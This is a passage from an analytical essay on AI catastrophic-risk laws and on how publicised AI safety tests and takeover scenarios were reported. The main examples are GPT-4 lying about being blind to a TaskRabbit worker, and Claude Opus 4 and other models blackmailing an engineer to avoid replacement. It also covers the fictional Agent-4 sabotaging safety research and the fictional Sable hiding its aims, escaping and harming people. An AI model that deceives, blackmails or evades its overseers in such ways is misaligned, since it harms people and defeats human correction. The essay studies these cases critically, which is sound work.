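SB 53 defined harm more precisely than SB 1047, which had left "mass casualties" undefined. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Evading control is thus listed separately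 from weapons and crime, but it counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to casualties or damage on that scale.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. One type occurs when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Legislators in effect asked companies to report the evidence from real use that Uuk and colleagues found missing from laboratory studies.

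New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version used the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million, and defined critical harm as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a weapon of mass destruction, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 but kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

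Both laws use a number for the first question and a short list of abilities and final steps for the second and third. Neither contains evidence or a probability, but SB 53 requires companies to disclose some evidence, which may be more useful to the next legislature than another set of findings.

### Loss of control in the European code

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The cluster in the earlier example would reach that threshold in 28 hours at full speed. In the introductory notes that explain the Act, lawmakers repeated almost word for word the diplomats' phrase from Bletchley about unintended issues of control.

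The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

That chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. This definition is close to the third link in the usual argument for an AI catastrophe, and it is much broader than SB 53's because it requires no deaths or damage.

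The code leaves it to companies to describe the steps from any of these sources to a disaster. For each risk, a signatory has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test its model's relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimate the harm's probability and severity in words or numbers. The code is thus the only one of these texts that requires someone to answer all five questions, although much of what companies submit goes to the Commission and not to the public.

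| Text | Models it covers | Harm it counts | How it treats loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked) | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | No figure | An ability to evade human control by deception |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million | Conduct with limited oversight that would be a crime in a person |
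| SB 53, 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | Evading the control of developer or user |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | 100 people or $1 billion | Conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime in a person |
| EU code, July 2025 | Presumed over 10^25 operations | No figure | People unable to direct, modify or shut down the model |

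### The scientific review

Newsom demanded empirical evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, was the governments' own attempt to find out how much there was. Its first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in January 2025.

The experts distinguished between passive and active loss of control. The passive kind resembles the "enfeeblement" described on the Center for AI Safety's website. In the active kind, a system works to undermine human control. This requires abilities such as deception, hacking and autonomous replication, and the system must also use them against its overseers, either because someone directs it to or because its aims are misaligned. Tests can measure these abilities fairly well, but they provide much less evidence about whether a system would use them this way.

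The experts broadly agreed that the systems of early 2025 couldn't cause such a scenario, though they had seen modest progress in the relevant abilities since the previous May. They disagreed about the future. Some considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but thought its severity justified attention. The report didn't average these views, which made it harder to quote than the survey's 5 per cent but less likely to suggest agreement that didn't exist.

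By the second edition, in February 2026, models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so good behaviour in a test was weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The experts still judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Both editions also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, while governments that wait for proof may get it too late. Newsom accepted in principle that waiting for proof was dangerous, but he vetoed the bill because of the risk of imposing useless rules.

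### Speculation or defined harm

Critics argued that laws like SB 1047 focus on speculative risks at the expense of harms that AI already causes. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made this objection in a letter to Wiener, saying the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener's reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), disputed the accuracy of several of her claims.

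Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) developed the criticism after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and several definitions of AI that relied on consciousness or sentience. They see the same pattern in politics, citing von der Leyen's speech and SB 1047, which they describe as framed in "a distinctly alarmist X-risk narrative". They support this by quoting a passage about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

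That passage comes from the first page of the Assembly committee's analysis, not from the bill. The analysis also begins with an open letter about human extinction. The phrase was roughly true of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, since outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that and nobody knew of a model above it. But the bill doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, and its definition of AI doesn't depend on consciousness. The criticism by Bareis and colleagues is fair to the documents that people used to promote the bill, which told the alarming story, but it mostly doesn't apply to the much drier legal definitions.

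Supporters could reply that the harms in the bill do not require a superintelligence. After the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described the aim as protecting the public from cyberattacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and automated crime. Criminals and soldiers have caused comparable harm without AI. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, did about $10 billion of damage, twenty times the bill's threshold. A model would only have to make such an attack easier for someone, or carry it out itself.

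The complaint about neglected harms is also weak in this case. Newsom noted in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. California's legislators had worked on both known and catastrophic risks, though this doesn't show that they divided their attention well, or that other governments did.

The reply is less satisfying for those who supported these laws because they feared extinction, since a rule about 50 casualties doesn't obviously reduce that risk. It would help only if a disaster were preceded by smaller warnings that officials could act on, such as a model caught deceiving its developer. People who expect AI abilities to grow gradually have reason to expect such warnings, but those who expect a sudden intelligence explosion of the kind Good described have much less, because the first reportable incident might be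 the one that causes extinction.

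## Laboratory tests that became headlines, 2023 to 2026

SB 53 and the European code of practice rely largely on companies to test their own models and report the results. Tests like these supply much of the evidence in the public debate, because testers can set up situations that would be rare or dangerous in real use. But most people hear about a test from a headline, a speech or a retelling rather than from the report, so what they learn depends on which details those accounts include.

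### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

A few lines in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, became one of the best-known anecdotes about AI. They describe a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to find out whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC connected early versions of the model to a program that let them run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of themselves.

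In OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 asks a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker half-jokingly asks whether the customer is a robot. GPT-4 reasons that it should not reveal that it is one and should make up an excuse, then tells the worker it has a vision impairment. The worker provides the answer.

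Vice reported that GPT-4 had hired an unwitting worker. In *Yuval Noah Harari asks*, a reposted essay from 2024, the historian wrote that GPT-4 "went on the online hiring site TaskRabbit and contacted a human worker". Both versions suggest that GPT-4 met an obstacle and found its own way around it.

In June 2023, Melanie Mitchell compared OpenAI's summary with a longer account on ARC's website and found that people had helped GPT-4 far more than the story suggested. The full transcript, which ARC later published as *The TaskRabbit example*, confirms this.

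| Step | OpenAI's summary | ARC's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a worker | GPT-4 messages one | The prompt tells GPT-4 to hire a person and gives it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 and the false name Mary Brown |
| Using the website | Not described | A researcher types and clicks for GPT-4 and describes each page to it in text |
| The original task | Not described | The worker opens an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service and asks nothing about who the customer is |
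| Getting help with a puzzle | GPT-4 asks the worker | GPT-4 plans to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself, and a researcher replaces this plan with a hint to ask the worker |
| The lie | GPT-4 claims a vision impairment | The same |
| Outcome | The worker provides the answer | The answer arrives too late, the puzzle expires and the researcher ends the test |

The lie is the only alarming detail that the transcript confirms. Nothing in the published text told GPT-4 to hide that it was an AI or to claim a disability. However, the false name already presented it as a human customer, and ARC withheld the exact wording of its prompts, so outsiders can't rule out further prompting toward the lie. The transcript is evidence that a 2023 model would invent a plausible lie to a stranger to get a task done, but not that GPT-4 could find a helper or get past a security check on its own.

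ARC's main finding was that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI printed this finding next to the anecdote and warned elsewhere that its examples were "cherry picked", but the anecdote spread much more widely than the finding. Journalists were only partly to blame, because OpenAI's own summary had already left out the hint, the researcher at the keyboard and the expired puzzle.

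Some retellings contained errors that made the story more reassuring. Futurism reported that testers had prompted the model that it "should not reveal that I am a robot", which would mean it lied because it was told to. OpenAI's text says only that the testers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and the quoted words were part of that reasoning. *Time*'s account was more accurate. According to *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blog post that traces the anecdote through several retellings, the magazine mentioned the researchers' hint and concluded that the best models could not get far on their own.

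### The drone that killed nobody

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a more frightening story at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain in May 2023. In it, a simulated AI drone had to find and destroy missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each target. Because the operator sometimes said no, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to reach it, PolitiFact reports.

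Vice ran a headline about a rogue drone killing its operator in a simulated Air Force test, and the military technology website The War Zone wrote that the drone went "full Terminator". The journalists Stratton and Kehrt recall social media filling with references to Skynet.

There had been no test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the story to the Society's own report on the summit, which the Society corrected on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation took place. But Hamilton still said that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

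An example shows why he thought so. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator tells it to spare three. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and bombing all ten earns 100. If the trainers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, that plan earns 50, but destroying the tower instead and bombing all ten still earns 100. The fault is in the scoring rule, as it was with OpenAI's circling race boat.

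The arithmetic can't show whether a real drone would behave this way. For the behavior to emerge, its designers would have to build a simulation in which the drone could fire on its own side and doing so stopped the operator's refusals. A program learning by trial and error would then have to discover this by chance. A real test would have recorded how many attempts that took and whether a sensible scoring rule prevented it, and Hamilton's critics could have examined the records.

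Hamilton's story includes a type of system, an ability and a clear order of events, so it answers the first three of the five questions unusually well. It also seemed to answer the fourth, because he presented it as a test result. As with Facebook's negotiating chatbots, a named institution and a familiar plot made the false part easy to believe. The correction removed the evidence for the danger but gave no reason to think the danger was impossible.

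### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail scenario

Anthropic did run the test behind the headlines of May 2025, and the result was worse than most people would have guessed. In the safety document for its new model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes asking the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

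Even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, the model threatened in 84 per cent of runs to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models also resorted to blackmail, but less often.

The scenario left Claude Opus 4 only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic designed it this way because the model strongly preferred ethical ways to avoid replacement, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when they were available.

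Language Log's *Self-aware LLMs?* quotes the TechCrunch headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article's first sentence described the model as frequently trying to blackmail developers, and its next paragraph explained that the company was fictional, so anyone who read only the headline would have missed this. A month later, Urbain (2025) opened *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators during stress-testing*, a story for the news agency AFP, by saying that Claude "lashed back" under threat of being unplugged. These words suggest anger, which nobody had measured, and a threat to a real person. Fortune (2025) was more careful, calling the test "fictional and highly contrived" and attributing the behaviour to a model that had survival-like objectives and no ethical options.

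The 84 per cent is the probability of blackmail given this scenario. To estimate how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use, one would multiply it by the probability that a model ends up in such a situation, with a secret at hand and no other way out. Nobody knew that second probability. If it were one in a million, blackmail would occur slightly less than once per million uses, and if it were one in a thousand, a thousand times as often.

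On 20 June Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. The Decoder reports that the models worked as email agents with access to sensitive company data and could send messages without human approval. In the main blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers had changed the scenario since May, so the 96 per cent does not mean that Claude Opus 4 had become worse.

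Some models used blackmail when the only pressure was a threat of replacement, and some when it was a conflict between their goal and the company's new direction. The behaviour largely disappeared when the researchers removed both pressures. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

One result can support either side of the debate. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. The model may behave worse when it thinks it isn't being tested, which would make laboratory results too optimistic. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the model may instead be less likely to remark that the scenario looks staged when it is already heading towards blackmail.

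Critics thought the episode was theatre. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, a reposted article, quotes Andrew Deck of the Nieman Journalism Lab, who noted that some people saw Anthropic's disclosures as "spin" to make its model seem powerful and the company responsible. Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, complained of breathless coverage of "cooperative role-playing systems". The role-playing explanation is probably partly right. An affair, a deadline and an incriminating email look like the plot of a thriller, and a system trained on vast amounts of human writing may continue the plot.

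The suspicion of marketing fits the June study less well, since competitors' models did much the same and Anthropic's own model tied for the highest rate. The role-playing explanation is also less reassuring than its supporters suggest. If a company connects a model to a real mailbox, a blackmail message the model writes while playing a part still reaches a real engineer. Wiener's learning machine could likewise do harm without intending to.

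A fair summary would have been that several leading models usually chose blackmail when testers left them no other way to avoid replacement. That result is weaker evidence about ordinary use than the headlines suggested, but it reveals more about the models than people who dismissed it acknowledged. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. Other laboratory tests have also found that some models resist human oversight under some conditions, though often less readily than in the blackmail scenario.

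### Claude Mythos Preview and the question of hype

The public argument about Claude Mythos Preview concerned the model's capabilities rather than its possible goals. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple used it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

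*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarizes the announcement as saying that the model had on its own found and exploited previously unknown flaws "in every major operating system and web browser". Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* describes two popular readings of the restricted release, as posturing before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing or as a sign of a real ability that the public had underestimated.

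In June the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills that most coverage had combined. An attacker must find a flaw, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt a computer's memory, and then exploit it by working out the exact input that turns the flaw into a crash or a break-in.

Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a few weeks later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is uncertain.

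This also explains why well-informed people had called the model ordinary. The Bank for International Settlements cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos passed 68.6 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, more than any earlier model, and GPT-5.5 then did better. According to Epoch AI, testers had worked with two versions of Mythos Preview, and the earlier one was close to GPT-5.5. The version that the Glasswing companies received was much stronger. On some benchmarks in the first comparisons, models also scored so close to the maximum that the results couldn't show which was better.

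The evidence about finding flaws was more mixed. In April, 21 notable organisations disclosed 142 per cent more serious software flaws than the 2025 baseline, and in May 262 per cent more. The browser maker Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human researchers. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and an older model with the same budget might also have found many flaws. The startup AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a published flaw is easier than finding it unaided, but the result does suggest that other models already had some of this ability.

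The most useful comparison came from curl, a data-transfer program that specialists have examined unusually thoroughly, including with earlier AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than earlier tools had. The gain in discovery was small on code that other tools had already searched, but most software has been examined far less thoroughly.

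By June, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities had reached about 1,500 a month, more than 3.5 times the record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). Defenders were finding far more flaws, but the count doesn't establish whether the cause was a better model or a larger effort. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance at even, and argued that the comparison with other models matters less than it seems, because society would still need to respond if all the leading models had become dangerous and people had noticed only with Mythos.

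The alarming reading held up best for exploitation. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were not just "hype", and that wide availability would force people to patch software much faster. In a later analysis of a real incident that year involving AI agents, Epoch AI judged that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were both very large leaps over the earlier trend. Dismissive accounts had left out the differences between the two versions and between the two skills, while enthusiastic accounts had left out the money.

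Mythos is also the only one of these four cases where the public could check a claim against many independent measurements within about two months. The claim named a model and an ability, and other groups had tests for that ability. The claim covers only one part of what a catastrophe would require, the means of harm. Nobody needed to show that the model had bad aims, since a criminal or a hostile government could supply those.

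### What a chimpanzee called Nim has to do with it

*Lessons from a Chimp*, published in July 2025, compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, wrote it with colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute.

Attempts to teach apes sign language began with exciting anecdotes. Washoe, a chimpanzee in Nevada, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Many people took this as a name she had invented, but she might have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was often repeating what his teachers had just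 signed. Nim's longest utterance had 16 signs, mostly "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" repeated in different orders. Terrace published his doubts in 1979, and much of the funding and enthusiasm for the field disappeared.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in research on scheming. They objected that researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often ran tests without proper controls, had no clear theory of what scheming is, and described results in words such as "pretend" or "want" that assume a humanlike mind. They also pointed out that a small, close-knit group of people who already worried about advanced AI wrote many of the papers, which raised the risk of groupthink. They asked for better experiments and more careful language, but did not argue that scheming is impossible or that nobody should study it.

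The TaskRabbit exchange illustrates their complaint. It was a single conversation that OpenAI picked because it was striking, and OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-4 told the truth in similar conversations. The researcher's hint also resembles the teachers' prompting of Nim.

Defenders of such tests usually say the aim is to find out what can happen, and a single case may be enough for that. A car maker whose brakes fail once on a test track doesn't need a failure rate to start investigating. ARC similarly said it helped because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. This is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't justify presenting the result as how models usually behave, as the retellings did.

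The complaint about missing controls is weaker against *Agentic Misalignment*, which appeared a few weeks before *Lessons from a Chimp*. *Agentic Misalignment* ran its scenarios many times, on many models, and removed the pressures one at a time. But it still says that models "chose" blackmail and "resisted" replacement, and its scenarios were contrived, so the complaint about language and the doubt about whether the results apply to real use both remain.

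Researchers studying apes had a handful of animals and years of ambiguous videotape, while AI testers can rerun the same scenario thousands of times and change one sentence. AI models also improve from year to year and chimpanzees don't, so a finding that today's models fail to scheme is weaker evidence about the future than Terrace's finding about Nim was. Summerfield and colleagues still make the stronger case on method. Because these tests are easy to repeat, it is harder to excuse publishing an anecdote without a rate.

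### Stories as training data

Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers, essays warning of takeover and news reports about blackmail, so the public debate about dangerous AI might make AI more dangerous. Alexander Turner, whose theorem about keeping options open appears in many arguments about power-seeking, raised this worry in a 2025 essay and called it self-fulfilling misalignment. A model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving their makers may learn that an AI system like itself does the same.

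Anthropic produced an accidental example while developing Claude Opus 4. The model's training text contained about 150,000 published transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which researchers had told a model that it worked with a fictional chicken company called Jones Foods. The transcripts did not include the instructions that explained the fiction. When a tester greeted an early version of Claude Opus 4 with "How are you?" and started the model's reasoning in the transcripts' format, it recited goals that included dismissing concerns about animal welfare and putting the company's interests first.

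Anthropic trained most of this behaviour away and began adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can keep them out of future training data. After several small experiments, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly. For example, later versions behaved no worse when testers prompted them to use the transcripts' format. The accident shows that a model can learn invented facts about itself from text, but it is weak evidence that stories make models hostile.

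Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They varied how much of each model's training data was about AI and how that text portrayed it. They then described situations in which an AI system had to act, and asked each model to choose between a well-behaved option and a misaligned one.

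| What the model read | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training text | 45% |
| The same, plus extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI | 51% |
| Ordinary text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% |
| Ordinary text, plus extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

Portrayals of AI clearly changed the answers, but the extra documents about misaligned AI had the smallest effect, raising the share of bad choices by six percentage points. Filtering lowered it by 14 points and good examples by 36. The first two models both scored close to 50 per cent, about what a model would score by guessing between two options. Perhaps ordinary text already contains so many descriptions of hostile machines that a few more make little difference, or perhaps the models had not seen enough descriptions of an AI system behaving well.

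The effects shrank but did not disappear when Tice and colleagues trained the text predictors further to act as assistants, the only kind of model the public uses. The models were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and they only had to pick answers to written questions, which is easier than acting over hours with real tools. The added documents were synthetic text about AI written for the experiment, so the results don't show what a novel like *Colossus* or a newspaper column about extinction would do.

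They do not show that stories caused the blackmail in Anthropic's tests either. Testing that would require putting two large models through the same scenario, identical except that one was trained without such stories. Training a leading model costs far too much for most researchers to do it twice.

The experiment gives little support for the idea that people who fear AI should write about it less, since adding good examples helped about six times as much as adding bad ones hurt. Developers choose their models' training data, so they can filter out the warnings or add better examples while people keep publishing the warnings for human readers.

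## A scenario, a book and a RAND report that spell out the steps, 2025 to 2026

Laboratory tests such as Anthropic's blackmail scenario examine only one or two steps in the usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2025 three groups of writers tried to describe all the steps, or the part people find hardest to believe. Forecasters published a month-by-month scenario in April, RAND researchers published a study in May of whether AI could physically kill everyone, and two campaigners against superintelligence published a book in September.

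### From coding assistant to takeover

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, which the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. The team complained that claims about the future "are often frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 readers.

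The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI models to speed up its own AI research. By late 2025 it has trained a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's SB 53. In March 2027 it builds Agent-3, which codes as well as the best human engineers but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, yet its research on better algorithms is only four times faster, partly because it lacks the chips to run all its experiments. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and by December OpenBrain has a superintelligence.

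The scenario is unusually detailed about how the models acquire the wrong aims. OpenBrain trains them mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Where its graders can check an answer, lying lowers a model's score. Elsewhere they can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so training rewards both. Agent-3 learns to please its overseers. Agent-4, after much more training of this kind, follows OpenBrain's rules only as far as it must, as some chief executives do with regulations, and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

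Researchers then add random noise to copies of Agent-4, which should make them worse at everything, but the copies get better at some safety research. The most likely explanation is that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work, and the noise disrupted the sabotage. Kokotajlo and his colleagues took the idea for this test from existing research. It is the most useful detail in the scenario because it could help distinguish a model with good aims from one that hides bad aims behind good behaviour.

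The evidence leaks to a newspaper. In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-5 then wins the government's trust with excellent advice, and the United States and China let AI systems run weapons programmes and robot factories. The two countries' systems agree on a joint successor that serves neither country, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the company slows down and humans remain in control. The AI Futures Project prefers slowing down but doesn't offer either ending as a plan.

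The forecasts are based on measured trends until the end of 2026 and are guesses after that. The team compares predicting Agent-4's later moves to predicting those of a much better chess player. Agent-5 succeeds through ordinary lobbying and office politics, without the easy plot shortcut of hypnotising anyone. The team thinks the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist.

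The forecast for the robot economy has a weaker basis. The team notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and reasons that a fully robotic economy might copy itself at least as fast. But a car factory buys its steel, electricity and computer chips from other companies, and an economy that copies itself would have to make those too.

### The forecast beneath the scenario

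The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder like Agent-3. One of its two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures coding tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and finds the longest ones that AI systems can usually complete. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The forecasters put the probability that the doublings would keep getting faster at roughly 40 per cent.

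On that curve, AI systems in early 2025 succeed four times in five at tasks that take a person 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the next two take about 4.05 and 3.65 months. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve reaches tasks of unlimited length by the end of 2028. The date is the same even if the starting tasks take a billionth of a second.

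This doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecasters used the curve only until tasks were long enough to count as superhuman coding. But the date depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, for which they had little evidence. A gentler curve with the same number of adjustable settings fits METR's data equally well, and on that curve AI systems manage tasks of a few months in 2030.

The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", begins by estimating when AI systems will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters then add time for each way real work is harder than the benchmark, such as much larger programs and less feedback. They fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but their simulation used their own estimates of the date instead. Lifland said the curve had informed those estimates.

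FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, agreed on the list of gaps but argued in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that closing them could take much longer. The benchmark tasks involve about 500 lines of code and eight hours of a skilled person's work, while a superhuman coder has to do everything a leading laboratory's best engineer does, 30 times as fast. *Comments on AI 2027* includes a broader objection, that people who close one set of gaps tend to discover more. A reply there accepts that this has happened before but says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. Neither side can settle this in advance, and the forecasters' estimates are hard to test because they describe technology that doesn't exist yet.

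The forecasters paid $500 to a critic who had found several mistakes, but they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In July 2025 they made their median date a year and a half later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the forecasters now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. They also replaced a graph on the scenario's website because they had drawn the original curve incorrectly.

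In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still expect the event to happen after 2029. The title *AI 2027* doesn't convey this. If the events came later, their order could stay the same, but some details couldn't, such as how far China is behind and which monitoring methods OpenBrain has.

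### Parables, training and a model called Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not predict the year of human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had signed the extinction statement, wrote the book with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. They compare extinction to an ice cube melting in hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, but nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They think that extinction is similarly easy to predict, but that its date and method are not.

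Many chapters open with a parable. In one, birdlike aliens care deeply about having the correct number of stones in their nests and assume any intelligent species would too. The parable illustrates that intelligence needn't come with human values. In another, an Aztec who sees a Spanish ship for the first time has no way to guess that the men on board can kill from a distance, which illustrates why a victim might not foresee the weapon. Neither parable is evidence that AI systems will have alien values or unforeseen weapons.

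The book's central argument is about how companies make models. Engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, but they don't choose the individual numbers and mostly can't interpret them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a system as grown, not crafted. Training rewards what a model does, and many different inner drives could produce the same behaviour. Those drives may lead to very different behaviour once the model is more capable or its situation changes.

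Their main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex. Those people then invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to satisfy its own drives in equally unexpected ways. They argue that humanity would survive very few of these outcomes, and that nobody could learn from the first failure because it would kill everyone.

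The evolution example is good evidence that optimising for a result doesn't necessarily create a desire for that result. It is weaker evidence about AI training, because evolution had no engineers who could inspect the results, change the training examples and try again. The experiment by Tice and colleagues also suggests that what developers put into training can matter a great deal. But it used small models, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what happens once a system can overpower its trainers.

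The middle of the book is a fictional story in which a company called Galvanic trains Sable, a model that reasons in a form its makers can't read. Sable works out that its makers would change its aims if they noticed them, so it hides those aims. It gets copies of itself out of the company, steals money and manipulates people into working for it. Later it causes an epidemic of cancers, and people hand more and more computing power to AI systems in the hope of a cure. The story includes resistance to correction and several means of harm, but it also depends on Sable staying hidden from everyone, including other AI systems.

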